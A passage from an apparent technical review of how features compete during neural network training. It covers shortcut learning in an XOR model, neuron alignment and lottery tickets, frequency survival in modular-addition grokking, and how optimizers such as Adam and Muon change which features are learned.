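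A single network would have room for the missing features. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a new network of the same kind also reaches an error of at most 0.001μ when trained to match the ensemble's outputs, a method called distillation. Suppose the headlights in a photograph of a car look slightly like a cat's eyes. The correct label is "car", but the ensemble also gives "cat" a small score. To reproduce that score, the new network has to learn the cat-eye feature, even though it already classifies the image correctly.

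Their experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, are consistent with this account. Ten ResNet-34 networks averaged 71.7% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, and their ensemble reached 76.9%. Training the sum of ten untrained networks as one model gave 68.9%, so the ensemble's gain did not come from its size. A single network distilled from the ensemble reached 73.7%.

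These figures don't identify the features each network missed, but a further test gives more direct evidence that the data contain several sufficient views. Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks on the intermediate channels of an existing network, then repeated the training with an eighth of the channels. In one configuration, single-network accuracy fell from 76.1% to 69.2%, but ensemble accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%.

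### A linear shortcut and an XOR signal

The earlier proofs fix some of the weights, take the width to infinity or describe only the end point. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow a finite ReLU network through training with both layers learning. Each input has d coordinates equal to 1 or −1. The label is

y = −x₁x₂

so it equals 1 exactly when x₁ and x₂ differ. This is the exclusive-or function, XOR, and neither coordinate alone has any correlation with it. The third coordinate is a *shortcut*: it equals the label in a share 1 − λ of the examples, called the majority, and has the opposite sign in the remaining minority. All other coordinates are noise.

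The network averages the outputs of *p* neurons. Each neuron's incoming weights start in a random direction with length θ, and its outgoing weight starts at θ or −θ. Training uses the logistic loss and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with step size η and a fresh batch at every step.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, with high probability, accuracy on the majority tends to 100% and accuracy on the minority to 0% as d grows. Minority accuracy falls below the 50% of random guessing because the network relies on the shortcut, which is always wrong for the minority. The theorem applies after about log(d)/η steps if θ shrinks like a power of d. Glasgow proved earlier that a network can learn XOR in that many steps when there is no shortcut. If θ shrinks only like a power of log d, the theorem applies slightly sooner, by a factor of log log d.

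Training passes through three phases:

| Phase | Steps, up to constants | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | √(log d)/(η√d) | Each neuron's shortcut weight takes the sign of its outgoing weight |
| Ib | log log d/η | The shortcut weight grows exponentially and comes to dominate the neuron |
| II | (log d/log log d + log(1/θ))/η | The shortcut grows more slowly while the signal stays small |

During the first two phases, the shortcut weight w and the signal weight v (the part of a neuron's weights that points in the right direction for XOR) change at each step by about

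shortcut: η(|w| + θ)

signal: at most η(|v| + θ · (log d)^C/√d), for a constant C

The shortcut and the signal both grow in proportion to their own size, so the shortcut does not have a faster exponential rate. Its advantage is an extra term, θ, present from the first step because the shortcut correlates directly with the label. The corresponding term for the signal is smaller by a factor of about √d (100 when d is 10,000), ignoring logarithms. A neuron gets a useful push toward XOR only to the extent that its weights already point that way. At this point, the shortcut has outgrown the signal but has not suppressed it.

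Suppression starts in phase II. Let g be the average margin that the shortcut produces. Majority examples then have margins near g and minority examples near −g, and the updates become

shortcut: ηw · (1 − λ − 1/(1 + e^(−g)))

signal: at most ηe^(−g) · w²v, plus a small term

The factor e^(−g) appears because the shortcut has already classified the majority examples. If all neurons have equally large shortcut weights, w² is about 2g, and the multiplier e^(−g) · w² is 0.74 at g = 1, 0.30 at g = 3 and 0.07 at g = 5. In the theorem, g grows only to about log log d, which is 2.6 for a million coordinates, so the slowdown is fairly weak, but it is enough because the signal also started far behind the shortcut.

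The proof requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the minority's share of the data must approach zero as d grows. It also requires more than (log d)⁵ neurons, up to constants, which is about 2,000 when d is 100. LaBonte and Muthukumar observed the same phases in a simulation with d = 100, λ = 0.1 and only 10 neurons, so the behavior does not seem to depend on having that many neurons.

### Delayed or lost

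If λ stays fixed, the shortcut eventually stops growing because the minority examples' gradient balances the majority's. The network classifies minority examples confidently but wrongly, so their gradient factors approach 1 while those of the majority approach 0. The minority also keeps supplying gradient for the signal. In simulations with larger λ, the shortcut weights rose and then fell, and several neurons learned the XOR signal around step 500. The neurons split into one group for the signal and one for the shortcut, so the network kept the shortcut after learning XOR.

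LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate the delay for a simplified model of one neuron whose shortcut weight has already reached its resting value. With γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ), the signal overtakes the shortcut after

ln(√γ/v(0)) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ)

units of time, each lasting 1/η steps. For a signal that starts at v(0) = 0.001, this gives:

| Minority share λ | Time until the signal overtakes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18 |
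| 1% | 84 |
| 0.1% | 571 |

For small λ, making the minority ten times rarer therefore makes the wait up to about ten times longer. The model is only a rough guide because it puts both features in one neuron, whereas the simulated networks used separate neurons. It also ties the outgoing weight to the size of the shortcut, so it wrongly predicts very slow learning when λ is close to 50% and the shortcut is nearly useless.

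Whether a suppressed feature recovers depends on the examples that the winning feature gets wrong. The noiseless data of Shah and colleagues and the data of Morwani and colleagues contain no such examples, so nothing pushes the network toward the other features. In the multi-view theorem such examples exist, but they are few and the network trains on them repeatedly, so it can memorize them. LaBonte and Muthukumar draw new examples at every step, which rules out memorization and leaves the signal as the only way to reduce the minority's loss. The amount of data should therefore matter, and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) predicts a shift from shortcuts to complex features as it grows.

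| Theorem | Loss | Regime | Which feature wins | Do the others recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pezeshki and colleagues | Cross-entropy with a weight penalty | Lazy | The stronger one gains at the other's expense | The theorem compares end points only; the weaker feature keeps a reduced response |
| Shah and colleagues | Hinge | Feature learning, first layer only | The linear coordinate | Not within the bounded number of steps covered |
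| Morwani and colleagues | Cross-entropy | Feature learning, infinite width | The linear coordinate | No, if training converges |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Cross-entropy | Feature learning, fixed training set | One of two features per class, set by the random start | Not in the same network, but an ensemble recovers them |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar, vanishing minority | Logistic | Feature learning, new data at every step | The linear shortcut | Not in the time needed to learn XOR alone |
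| LaBonte and Muthukumar, fixed minority, one-neuron model | Logistic | Feature learning, simplified equations | The shortcut first, then XOR | Yes, after a delay that grows as the minority gets rarer |

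## Experiments that track the competition in small networks

The theorems above predict winners under idealized conditions. Three experimental studies tracked the competitors throughout training, in networks small enough to make this practical. In the first study, neurons compete to represent the same direction. In the second, groups of similar examples compete inside one neuron, and in the third, frequencies compete to become part of a network's representation of numbers.

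### How a neuron's angle affects its growth

Pinson's classifiers have two output scores, one per class. Each ReLU neuron acts as a linear function on its active examples, those that give it a positive sum, and gradient descent trains it only on these. Training pulls the neuron's incoming weights in the direction of a vector γ, whose length is g. This vector is the average of the active inputs, each weighted by the network's error on it and counted as negative if the neuron's output makes that error worse.

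Let A be the length of the neuron's outgoing weight vector, B the length of its incoming one, and δ the angle between the incoming weights and γ. Once the outgoing weights have settled into their final direction, and with the learning rate absorbed into the unit of time,

dA/dt = B · g · cos δ

dB/dt = A · g · cos δ

These are the equations for a product of two weights from the two-feature example, with g · cos δ in place of the covariance. If A and B start equal, their product a therefore follows

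da/dt = 2g · cos δ · a

(The derivation in the paper's appendix gives a factor of 2 that the main text omits.) The growth rate is therefore proportional to the cosine of the angle. If the angles stayed fixed, a neuron at 37° would grow 251-fold and one at 60° only 32-fold in the time a perfectly aligned neuron grew 1,000-fold.

Pinson divides training into alignment, unlocking and racing. During alignment, the outgoing weights come to either raise the score of the first class and lower that of the second, or do the reverse. The incoming weights then turn toward γ, which at this stage is proportional to the sum of the active examples from one class minus the sum from the other. Neurons that start in similar directions have similar active examples, so they turn toward similar targets and come to share even more examples. A neuron at right angles to its target turns without growing, and it unlocks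 when the angle is small enough for it to grow noticeably. During racing, the best-aligned neurons reduce the error, which shortens γ for the whole group.

Groups of neurons can go through these stages at different times. On a toy dataset of four clusters at different distances from the origin, the loss fell in four steps, and four groups of neurons each aligned at a different speed.

### How large the lead becomes

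The prediction of an ever-growing lead depends on the angles staying fixed, but gradient descent changes them. It moves the incoming weights along γ, so the component C in that direction grows while the perpendicular part stays as it was. For a constant γ and a fixed set of active examples, the equations become

dA/dt = g · C

dC/dt = g · A

The sum A + C grows exponentially and the difference A − C decays, each at a rate that is the same for every neuron in the group. All the neurons end up aligned, and from then on the ratios between their sizes stay fixed. A neuron that starts at 60° ends up 56% as large as one that starts perfectly aligned. If the angles had stayed fixed, it would have been 3% as large after the 1,000-fold growth in the example above.

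In *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind for a ReLU network that learns a linear function of Gaussian inputs. Both layers train together from a small initialization, one example at a time. With four or more neurons, infinitely many arrangements fit the function exactly, including some in which no neuron points along the function's own direction. Under the theorem, training still brings every neuron close to that direction or its opposite. Within each group, a neuron's share of the total size is proportional to its initial value of (A + C)².

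Their experiments closely match the prediction. They ran 20 trials with 20-dimensional inputs at each of three widths (4, 16 and 64 neurons), starting all neurons at the same size. The correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and observed shares was at least 0.948 at every width. In a separate run with 1,000 neurons, every neuron stayed within 3° of its final direction from step 4,340 onward, but the loss did not fall below one millionth until step 6,440.

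In this setting, the winner takes a larger share, but the losers keep growing too. Under the theorem's starting conditions, one neuron's share can be at most about 44 times another's. The gap can be larger on real data, where neurons that are active on different examples can have different values of g and so keep growing at different rates.

### Tests on photographs

Pinson trained networks of 250 neurons to separate grayscale photographs of airplanes and cats from photographs of cars and birds. After training, Pinson merged neurons whose weight vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine of at least 0.999. A single larger neuron can replace exactly aligned ReLU neurons without changing the output.

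| Starting weights | Training images | Batch size | Result of merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 200 | 4 | 150 neurons remain, and the loss rises by 0.1% |
| Usual scale (standard deviation 0.01) | 200 | 4 | Not possible without affecting the loss |
| Usual scale | 2,000 | 32 | Not possible without affecting the loss |

Pinson attributes the last result to the network having fewer parameters than samples. But 250 neurons with 1,024 inputs each have 256,000 incoming weights, far more than the number of images. A more likely reason, which Pinson also gives for weaker selection in general, is that more varied data contain more useful directions, so fewer neurons compete for each one. The batch size also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more data.

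Merging neurons tests only whether they align. The evidence that some outgrow others comes from plots of each neuron's size against its angle. With very small starting weights, the angle at the start of training predicted to a large degree which neurons would end up largest. In the other two settings, the angle early in training still helped predict this, though the pattern was less sharp. Pinson doesn't report correlation coefficients for these relationships.

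The plot of neuron size against cosine at step 500, just before the loss dropped, is ambiguous. Size rises steeply as the cosine approaches 1, which Pinson interprets as exponential growth driven by alignment. But the perpendicular part of a neuron's incoming weights hardly changes, so any neuron that has grown a lot must also be well aligned. The same curve would appear if all neurons grew at the same rate after turning. The starting angles are better evidence because growth can't have influenced them.

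### Lottery tickets

Pinson uses the race to explain *lottery tickets*. In 2019, Frankle and Carbin trained networks, deleted the smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their starting values and trained again. The much smaller networks matched the originals' accuracy, but only when trained from those starting values. According to the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, a large random network contains such a trainable subnetwork. Frankle and Carbin also conjectured, but did not test, that gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialized subnetwork, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidates.

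In Pinson's account, the winning tickets are the neurons that start closest to a useful direction. They grow early and become large enough to survive pruning, while the drop in error keeps the others small. This would explain why researchers can identify tickets early in training and reuse them on similar datasets, because such datasets share many useful directions. It also fits the finding that the signs of the starting weights matter more than their exact values, since the signs largely determine a neuron's direction. Pinson did not test the account by pruning the small neurons or retraining the large ones alone.

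Even if the account is right, the starting weights are not enough to identify every winner, because the relevant angle is the one at unlocking, and a neuron's active examples and target direction can change before then. Groups also learn at different speeds, so pruning at a fixed early step could delete a slow group that the network needs later. After the loss drops, the biases grow and the target directions shift, so a neuron that started badly may be close to a new target.

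Other neurons can also affect whether a ticket succeeds. In *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) trained networks of four neurons to imitate another four-neuron network and kept the starting weights that led to a perfect fit. When they added a fifth neuron with random weights, only about 65% of runs succeeded. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, they restored some pruned connections with weights chosen to oppose the ticket's first gradient, and accuracy fell.

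Martinelli and colleagues conclude that a winning ticket can win only if the rest of the network loses its influence during training. They argue that extra neurons help mainly by adding directions along which training can escape poor solutions. They also point out that Pinson's analysis relies on fixed sets of active examples and vanishingly small starting weights. Their results are evidence against the idea that a good subnetwork wins regardless of the rest of the network, but are compatible with a competition in which neurons influence one another through the shared error.

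Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, found evidence for both a head start and interference. They trained toy networks on logical clauses and measured how far each neuron's starting weights were from the code for a feature in the final network. Winning tickets corresponded to places where the starting weights were already close to a final code. Some of these places were lost during training, most often at neurons crowded with many features.

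### Clusters of examples inside one neuron

In *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations*, Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2026) study how a single neuron comes to respond to some examples of a class and not others. Carbonnelle's doctoral thesis, *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022), contains an earlier and fuller account of the experiments.

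Each input is a list of 500 numbers built from one of 30 patterns. A pattern sets five entries to 1 and the rest to 0, and no two patterns set the same entry to 1. Every entry then receives random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. Each class contains 15 patterns, and the training labels identify the class but not the pattern.

A linear rule can add the 75 entries used by one class and subtract the 75 used by the other. The signal is then 5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √150 = 4.9, so the rule is right about 85% of the time. A detector for one pattern needs only five entries, which give the same signal with a noise standard deviation of 0.9. A network with 1,000 ReLU neurons reached 96.1% accuracy on test data, so it must have learned more than the linear rule.

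The researchers recorded each pattern's average *pre-activation* in a neuron, which is the weighted sum before ReLU. They examined the neurons with the largest outgoing weights in a sample of 50. In each one, training raised the pre-activations that were already highest within one class and lowered those of other patterns in the same class. Some neurons ended up separating patterns of the same class more widely than they separated the two classes. Different neurons favored different patterns because their random starting weights differed. Peiffer and colleagues call this "winner-take-most", since several patterns can win in the same neuron. Carbonnelle also observed it in a network that learned to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9.

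The effect disappeared when the researchers removed any one of three conditions:

- **Several hidden neurons.** If one neuron stops responding to a pattern, another has to classify it.
- **A nonlinear activation.** With ReLU, examples that don't activate a neuron contribute nothing to the gradient of its incoming weights.
- **Enough noise.** With a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.4, the effect did not appear.

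In all three cases, the neurons separated only the two classes, and test accuracy was between 80% and 84%, close to that of the linear rule. (The network trained with little noise was presumably tested on noisier data, since at a noise level of 0.1 the linear rule is almost never wrong.)

Peiffer and colleagues say that noise matters because it creates difficult examples that resemble the opposite class more than their own. The linear rule gets these examples wrong. They make up about 15% of examples at a noise level of 0.4, but only about one in 45,000 at 0.1, so a training set of 15,000 examples at the lower noise level would probably contain none.

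At first, the network learns the easy examples and the loss on the difficult ones rises. Around the sixth training step, the difficult examples account for as much of the total loss as the easy ones, and the neuron's weights on the losing patterns begin to fall. This happens because difficult examples from the opposite class contain noise that looks like the patterns a neuron responds to, so correcting the error on them lowers the neuron's weights on those patterns. Only patterns with many active examples supply enough gradient to offset this. As the pre-activations for the other patterns fall, ReLU switches off more of their examples, which reduces their gradient further.

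This is stronger evidence of suppression than a feature that stops growing. Averaged over training, a stronger response to the losing patterns would have reduced the loss on them, yet the neuron's response fell. Gradients from other examples drove it down, and these gradients became dominant because the network had already learned the easy examples.

The cause of the push is less certain, because removing ReLU or using a single neuron also limits what the network can represent, and lowering the noise changes every example. A more direct test would remove only the difficult examples. The researchers did not measure how accurately the starting pre-activations predict the winners. They also used an optimizer called Layca, which controls how far each layer's weights rotate, so the timing may differ under ordinary gradient descent.

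In further experiments, Carbonnelle found that accuracy and the strength of the selection tended to change together. With a tenth of the training data, patterns within a class separated less and accuracy fell to 81.0%. Training first on the same patterns with randomly reassigned classes raised accuracy to 88.1%, because the neurons already distinguished the patterns when the second task began. A neuron's early preference for some patterns can therefore come from a previous task as well as from random weights.

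### Circles in modular addition

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues tracked frequencies in networks trained on modular addition with *p* = 59. Each number has an *embedding*, a trainable list of 128 values, and two hidden layers of 100 neurons compute the answer from the embeddings of the two inputs. A frequency k corresponds to a circle on which the number t sits at the angle 2πkt/59. The random initial embeddings contain all 29 possible circles at similar strengths, but usually only three to five remain after training.

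The researchers measured each frequency's signal, the squared size of its component in the embeddings. They used 10 random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other starting weights and the training data. The correlation between a frequency's starting signal and how often it survived was 0.85. They also changed the size of one frequency before training. It survived almost every time when they made it much larger than average and rarely when they made it much smaller, so the starting signal does affect survival.

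How quickly a frequency's signal changed in the first few steps also helped predict survival. A linear classifier that used this rate and the signal itself was right 83.8% of the time. This accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the frequencies in the test set survived. If three to five of 29 survive, a classifier that always predicts death is right 83% to 90% of the time. How closely the starting embedding resembled a perfect circle had no clear effect. In the theorem of He and colleagues, by comparison, the frequencies in a neuron start at equal size and the one with the best-aligned phases wins.

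More circles survived as the researchers widened the embedding from 16 to 128 values. They compare width to the resources of an ecosystem. Once the embedding has at least as many values as there are numbers to represent, even a random embedding almost certainly contains a perfect circle of every frequency, which a suitable linear projection can extract. When they froze the embeddings and trained only the other layers, the test loss dropped sharply at a width of about 59.

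More frequencies can survive training than the task requires. In a normally trained network, keeping only three circles gave a loss near zero, while keeping one or two did not. But when the researchers deleted all but the two eventual strongest frequencies before training, the network learned the task with those two and reached a loss of about 10⁻⁷. When they instead kept two randomly chosen frequencies, the network had difficulty learning the task and ended with at least three circles.

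### Why linear equations fit the circles

The Lotka–Volterra equations from the two-feature example describe competition through products of two species' sizes. For 29 frequencies, each equation has hundreds of such terms. Ding and colleagues found that equations of this kind fitted the measured rates of change almost perfectly but became unstable when used to reconstruct the whole course of training. A simpler linear model worked better:

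dx_i/dt = a_i1 · x_1 + … + a_i29 · x_29 + b_i

Here x_i is the signal of frequency i. The fit remained good when the researchers forced most coefficients to zero. They interpret a positive coefficient between two frequencies as collaboration and a negative one as competition. They suggest that linear equations work because wide networks train almost linearly, as in the lazy regime.

Weight decay is another possible explanation. At the researchers' settings, it shrinks every weight by 0.5% per step, so a signal that the loss does not reinforce shrinks by about 1% per step. This decay is exactly linear in the signal, and would leave only about 0.004% of it after 1,000 steps. The researchers fitted their model to the first 1,000 steps because weight decay dominated afterwards, but it was already strong during those steps. Because most frequencies die out, a linear model can fit much of the data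 without describing any interaction between them.

The linear model also allows a frequency with zero signal to start growing, which is impossible in the Lotka–Volterra equations. This happened in some experiments. When the researchers left only the eventual strongest frequency in the starting embedding, other frequencies reappeared and the network finished with four circles.

These revivals are the best evidence in the study that frequencies affect each other's survival. In ordinary runs, many frequencies die despite starting with a substantial signal, but a frequency can start with no signal and survive when most of its competitors are missing. A plausible reason is that a few strong circles normally reduce the loss so much that the gradient can no longer offset weight decay on the others. Without weight decay, all the frequencies survived, and the network failed to generalize.

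A newer analysis of modular addition, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), explains the losses without any interaction between frequencies. In its equations, the frequencies in a group of neurons evolve independently, and the first to grow explosively becomes dominant. Weight decay limits the time available for this growth, and the starting weights determine which frequencies can grow fast enough. The revivals suggest that this account is incomplete for the whole network, where the presence of one circle can change how much the network gains from another.

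### Faster growth or suppression

| Study | What the winner had at the start | What happened to the losers | Evidence for suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinson | A smaller angle to the target direction | They stayed small | Follows from the equations, but no experiment isolates it |
| Tsikouras and colleagues | A larger outgoing weight and a larger component along the target | They grew and kept a smaller, fixed share | Growth slowed for the whole group, without changing the shares |
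| Peiffer and colleagues | A higher average pre-activation in the neuron | The neuron's response to them fell | Direct: the response fell although a higher one would have helped |
| Ding and colleagues | A larger signal, often with a more favorable early rate of change | They decayed almost to zero | Partial: weight decay removed them, but survival also depended on which others were present |

In every study, random initialization gave the winner an advantage, but the type of advantage differed. It was a neuron's angle to a target, its response to a cluster or the strength of a frequency, so a measurement that predicts the winner in one competition may be useless in another.

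An experiment can separate suppression from slow growth by removing the winner or by introducing a competitor after the winner has learned. Lillo and Cheney (2026) took the second approach in *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity*. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100 with some neurons switched off, then activated more neurons as training went on. The new neurons were about as active as the established ones but received much weaker gradients, and the difference in gradients persisted during further training.

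This fits suppression by earlier learners, but it could also come from amplification. Each neuron in a layer receives its gradient through its outgoing weights, and the new neurons' outgoing weights were still at their starting values. The new neurons may also have responded mainly to examples the network already classified well. Lillo and Cheney did not separate these causes. The disadvantage was weak in small fully connected networks, and it did not stop the image classifiers from performing well. With half of the editable neurons active at the end, the growing network reached 54.3% accuracy, versus 49.7% for a network that trained with all its neurons from the start.

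## Experiments that change the training settings

A training setting can change which feature wins, how large its lead becomes, or just how soon it becomes active. Accuracy alone rarely distinguishes these effects, and in a short run, a feature that becomes active late looks the same as one that never does. The most informative experiments therefore change one setting and measure the features directly.

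### Initialization scale

Smaller starting weights should make selection more complete, and larger ones should move training into the lazy regime, where no feature becomes much stronger than the others. Pinson's merging test is consistent with this, since it worked only with very small starting weights. Output scale has a similar effect. Simon and colleagues point out that multiplying a network's output by a small factor promotes feature learning, while a large factor makes training lazy, even at ordinary widths. With a small factor, the hidden weights have to change more to fit the same target.

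The effect of initialization scale can be weak or temporary. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that smaller initial weights strengthened alignment, as the theory of deep linear networks predicts, but only slightly. In the exactly solvable model of *How are linear representations learned?* (2026), smaller initial weights raise the peak that a quantity called abstraction reaches during training but don't change its final value.

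The relative scale of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights can determine the winner even when the network's starting function stays the same. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) uses the fact that a ReLU neuron's contribution depends only on the direction of its incoming weights and on the product *ar*, where *a* is its outgoing weight and *r* is the length of its incoming weight vector. Multiplying *a* by 10 and dividing *r* by 10 leaves the contribution unchanged but changes how fast the direction turns during training, because that speed is proportional to *a/r*.

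Wang starts eight neurons with the same direction and the same contribution, and trains them to imitate a single ReLU neuron that points elsewhere. If all eight have the same ratio *a/r*, they stay identical and each learns an eighth of the target. In a second network, *a*² − *r*² is 32 for one neuron and −32 for the other seven. At the start of training, that one neuron turns about 65,000 times as fast as the others. It learns the whole target, and the contributions of the other seven fall to zero. The two networks start with the same predictions and converge to the same predictions, so at both points they differ only in their weights.

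Wang proves this outcome for Gaussian inputs, a starting angle of at most 60° and a sufficiently large imbalance. Once the favored neuron fits the target, the error decays too quickly for the other neurons to turn much further. They still point in the wrong direction, so training removes their contributions, which would add error. Giving the imbalance to a different neuron makes that neuron the winner. In experiments with two competing features, changing only these relative scales changed which neurons learned which feature.

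Other changes to the starting weights affect only how quickly networks learn features. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), networks learned the features for modular addition faster when their output weights started at zero.

### Learning rate and gradient noise

Large steps can let a network learn a weak feature after it has fitted the data through a strong one. In *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2024) study synthetic data in which every example contains a weak signal and most also contain a strong one. With small steps, the network fits the data through the strong signal, and its response to the weak signal stays near its starting size. With steps large enough to make the output oscillate around the label, the network also learns the weak signal.

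A model with one weight per signal shows why the oscillation does not average out. Let the target be 1 and the output be *w*², where *w* is the weight on the strong signal and the weak signal's contribution is still negligible. Each step of size *h* multiplies *w* by 1 + *h*(1 − *w*²). At *h* = 1.2 the output cannot settle at 1 and alternates between about 0.54 and 1.30, which gives residuals of 0.465 and −0.298. The positive residual is larger because moving *w* from its low value to its high value takes a larger percentage change than moving it back.

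If the weak signal's vector is half as long, its weight takes steps a quarter of the size. Two steps multiply that weight by

(1 + 0.3 × 0.465) · (1 − 0.3 × 0.298) ≈ 1.037

so it grows 100-fold in about 250 steps. With small steps the residual would have shrunk to zero and this growth would have stopped. The step size therefore changes how completely the strong feature wins, as it did for duplicate features in the work of Kim and Lee.

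Lu and colleagues' theorem for a single training example assumes that the oscillation continues and stays above a fixed minimum size. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs, a learning rate of 0.75 made the loss oscillate and gave higher test accuracy than a rate of 0.01. This result is consistent with the theory, but it does not show which features the larger steps added. Larger steps also do not always have a consistent effect on a network's weights. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* found that, on CIFAR-10, the layers' weights were most closely balanced at a learning rate of 0.01 and less balanced at higher and lower rates.

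Random batches also add noise to each gradient. This noise averages to zero, so at any given weights it doesn't change the expected step of plain gradient descent. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that the noise has a systematic effect when the optimizer transforms the gradient nonlinearly, as Muon does.

### Weight decay and the stages of grokking

In one modular addition experiment with *p* = 23, He and colleagues trained a network on a random 75% of the number pairs with a weight decay of 2.0. The network showed grokking, or delayed generalization, and they divided the run into three stages.

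The first stage is memorization, in which the weights grow quickly, which reduces the loss. All frequencies in a neuron grow, though at different speeds, so the leading one remains mixed with the others. The network first fits pairs that the training set contains in both orders, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. Accuracy on the remaining training pairs drops to zero before the network fits those too.

After memorization, the network also answers a test pair correctly if it trained on the same numbers in the opposite order. It adds the contributions of its two inputs and cannot distinguish their order, so these correct answers are not generalization. With 75% of the pairs used for training, about 72% of the test pairs have their reversed version in the training set, and the network fails on the rest.

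In the second stage, the leading frequency keeps growing while weight decay prunes the others, and the test loss drops sharply. In the third stage, which starts around step 10,000, weight decay dominates and slowly moves test accuracy toward 100%. If the step size was 0.0001, as in the main experiments, decay alone would shrink an unsupported weight by 0.02% per step, leaving about 14% of it after 10,000 steps. This is slow enough to account for much of the delay.

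In this account, weight decay makes the selection more complete but does not choose the winner, because the winning frequency is already ahead when the pruning starts. The order of events supports this but does not isolate the effect of decay. Ding, Guo and colleagues made a more direct comparison. Without weight decay, their modular addition networks kept every frequency and failed to generalize. Both results come from small arithmetic tasks.

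### Adam and the loss of the head start

Adam, the default optimizer for many large networks, divides each weight's average gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. Without the averaging, only the gradient's sign remains, so every weight moves by the same amount per step. Larger weights and stronger features no longer lead to faster growth.

In the two-feature model with strengths 1 and 0.5, both weights of each coefficient would grow at a constant rate of 1. Starting from one millionth, the two coefficients would stay equal until the weaker feature reached its full value at *t* = 0.71. The stronger feature would reach its full value at *t* = 1. Under gradient flow, by contrast, the stronger feature had nearly reached its full value before the weaker one became noticeable.

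In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove a related difference between gradient flow and sign descent for ReLU networks. One class in their data forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters at the upper and lower right. The horizontal coordinate separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary also uses the vertical one. Gradient flow turns every neuron toward the horizontal axis, while sign descent turns the neurons that respond to the second class toward the two diagonals, so that network uses both coordinates. Suppression cannot explain the difference, because the proof uses a linear loss and the residual therefore never shrinks.

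Their experiments with shortcuts, run with SGD and Adam, gave larger differences than this toy problem, where Adam's advantage in accuracy was below one percentage point:

| Data | Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a colored patch | Accuracy after swapping the colors | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digit above a photograph | Worst-group accuracy | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Digit above a photograph | The same, after refitting the last layer | 71.0% | 84.7% |
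| Simple and complex Boolean functions | Correlation with the complex function after refitting | 0.51 | 0.87 |

In the second test, the digit agrees with the label in 95% of the training examples, and the photograph agrees with it in all of them. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of digit and photograph that the network classifies worst. For networks trained with SGD, refitting only the last layer raised this accuracy from below 1% to 71%. The hidden layers therefore contained much of the information about the photograph, even though the output barely used it.

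Vasudeva and colleagues also compared the optimizers on four benchmarks with known shortcuts, two of photographs and two of text. Adam had higher worst-group accuracy on all four. The effect therefore extends beyond synthetic data, although these benchmarks measure only the network's predictions, not individual features during training.

### Muon and batch noise

Muon applies a similar idea to whole weight matrices. It splits each update matrix into its singular directions and makes their strengths roughly equal. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) show that a simplified version learns all the directions of a two-layer linear network at the same speed. In linear attention, it trains all heads at once, whereas gradient flow activates them one after another.

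Learning features together speeds up the weaker ones, but whether it protects a network from a shortcut depends on how strong the shortcut is. Dragutinović and colleagues added a pixel to images of handwritten digits, in a different position for each digit. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer than Muon did and reached higher accuracy on images without the pixel. As they made the pixel brighter, Muon became the more accurate of the two on those images, because SGD now learned the pixel first.

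Learning several features at once can also prevent a network from finding structure they share. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The one trained with SGD continued sequences with the unseen step −2 almost as well as those with step 2, but the one trained with Muon did poorly. The researchers did not test whether this happens in large models.

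Small batches can restore some of the ordering that Muon removes. Jacobs and Burkholz start from the fact that the average sign of a noisy gradient still depends on its size. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 5, the average sign is about 0.16 for a gradient of 1 and 0.08 for a gradient of 0.5. With almost no noise, both averages are close to 1. Under large noise and small steps, a coefficient θ with target λ in a linear network of L layers follows, up to a rescaling of time,

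dθ/dt = θ^(1 − 1/L) · (λ − θ)

Stronger features again grow faster, but their growth rate depends less on θ than under gradient flow, so the features overlap more. Increasing the depth separates them more.

Noise also changed the final solution in their experiment with a 20-layer diagonal network. Full-batch sign descent reached a low loss with many nonzero coefficients, while with small batches it recovered the five coefficients that generated the data. Adding artificial noise to the full-batch gradient had the same effect, so the result did not require small batches.

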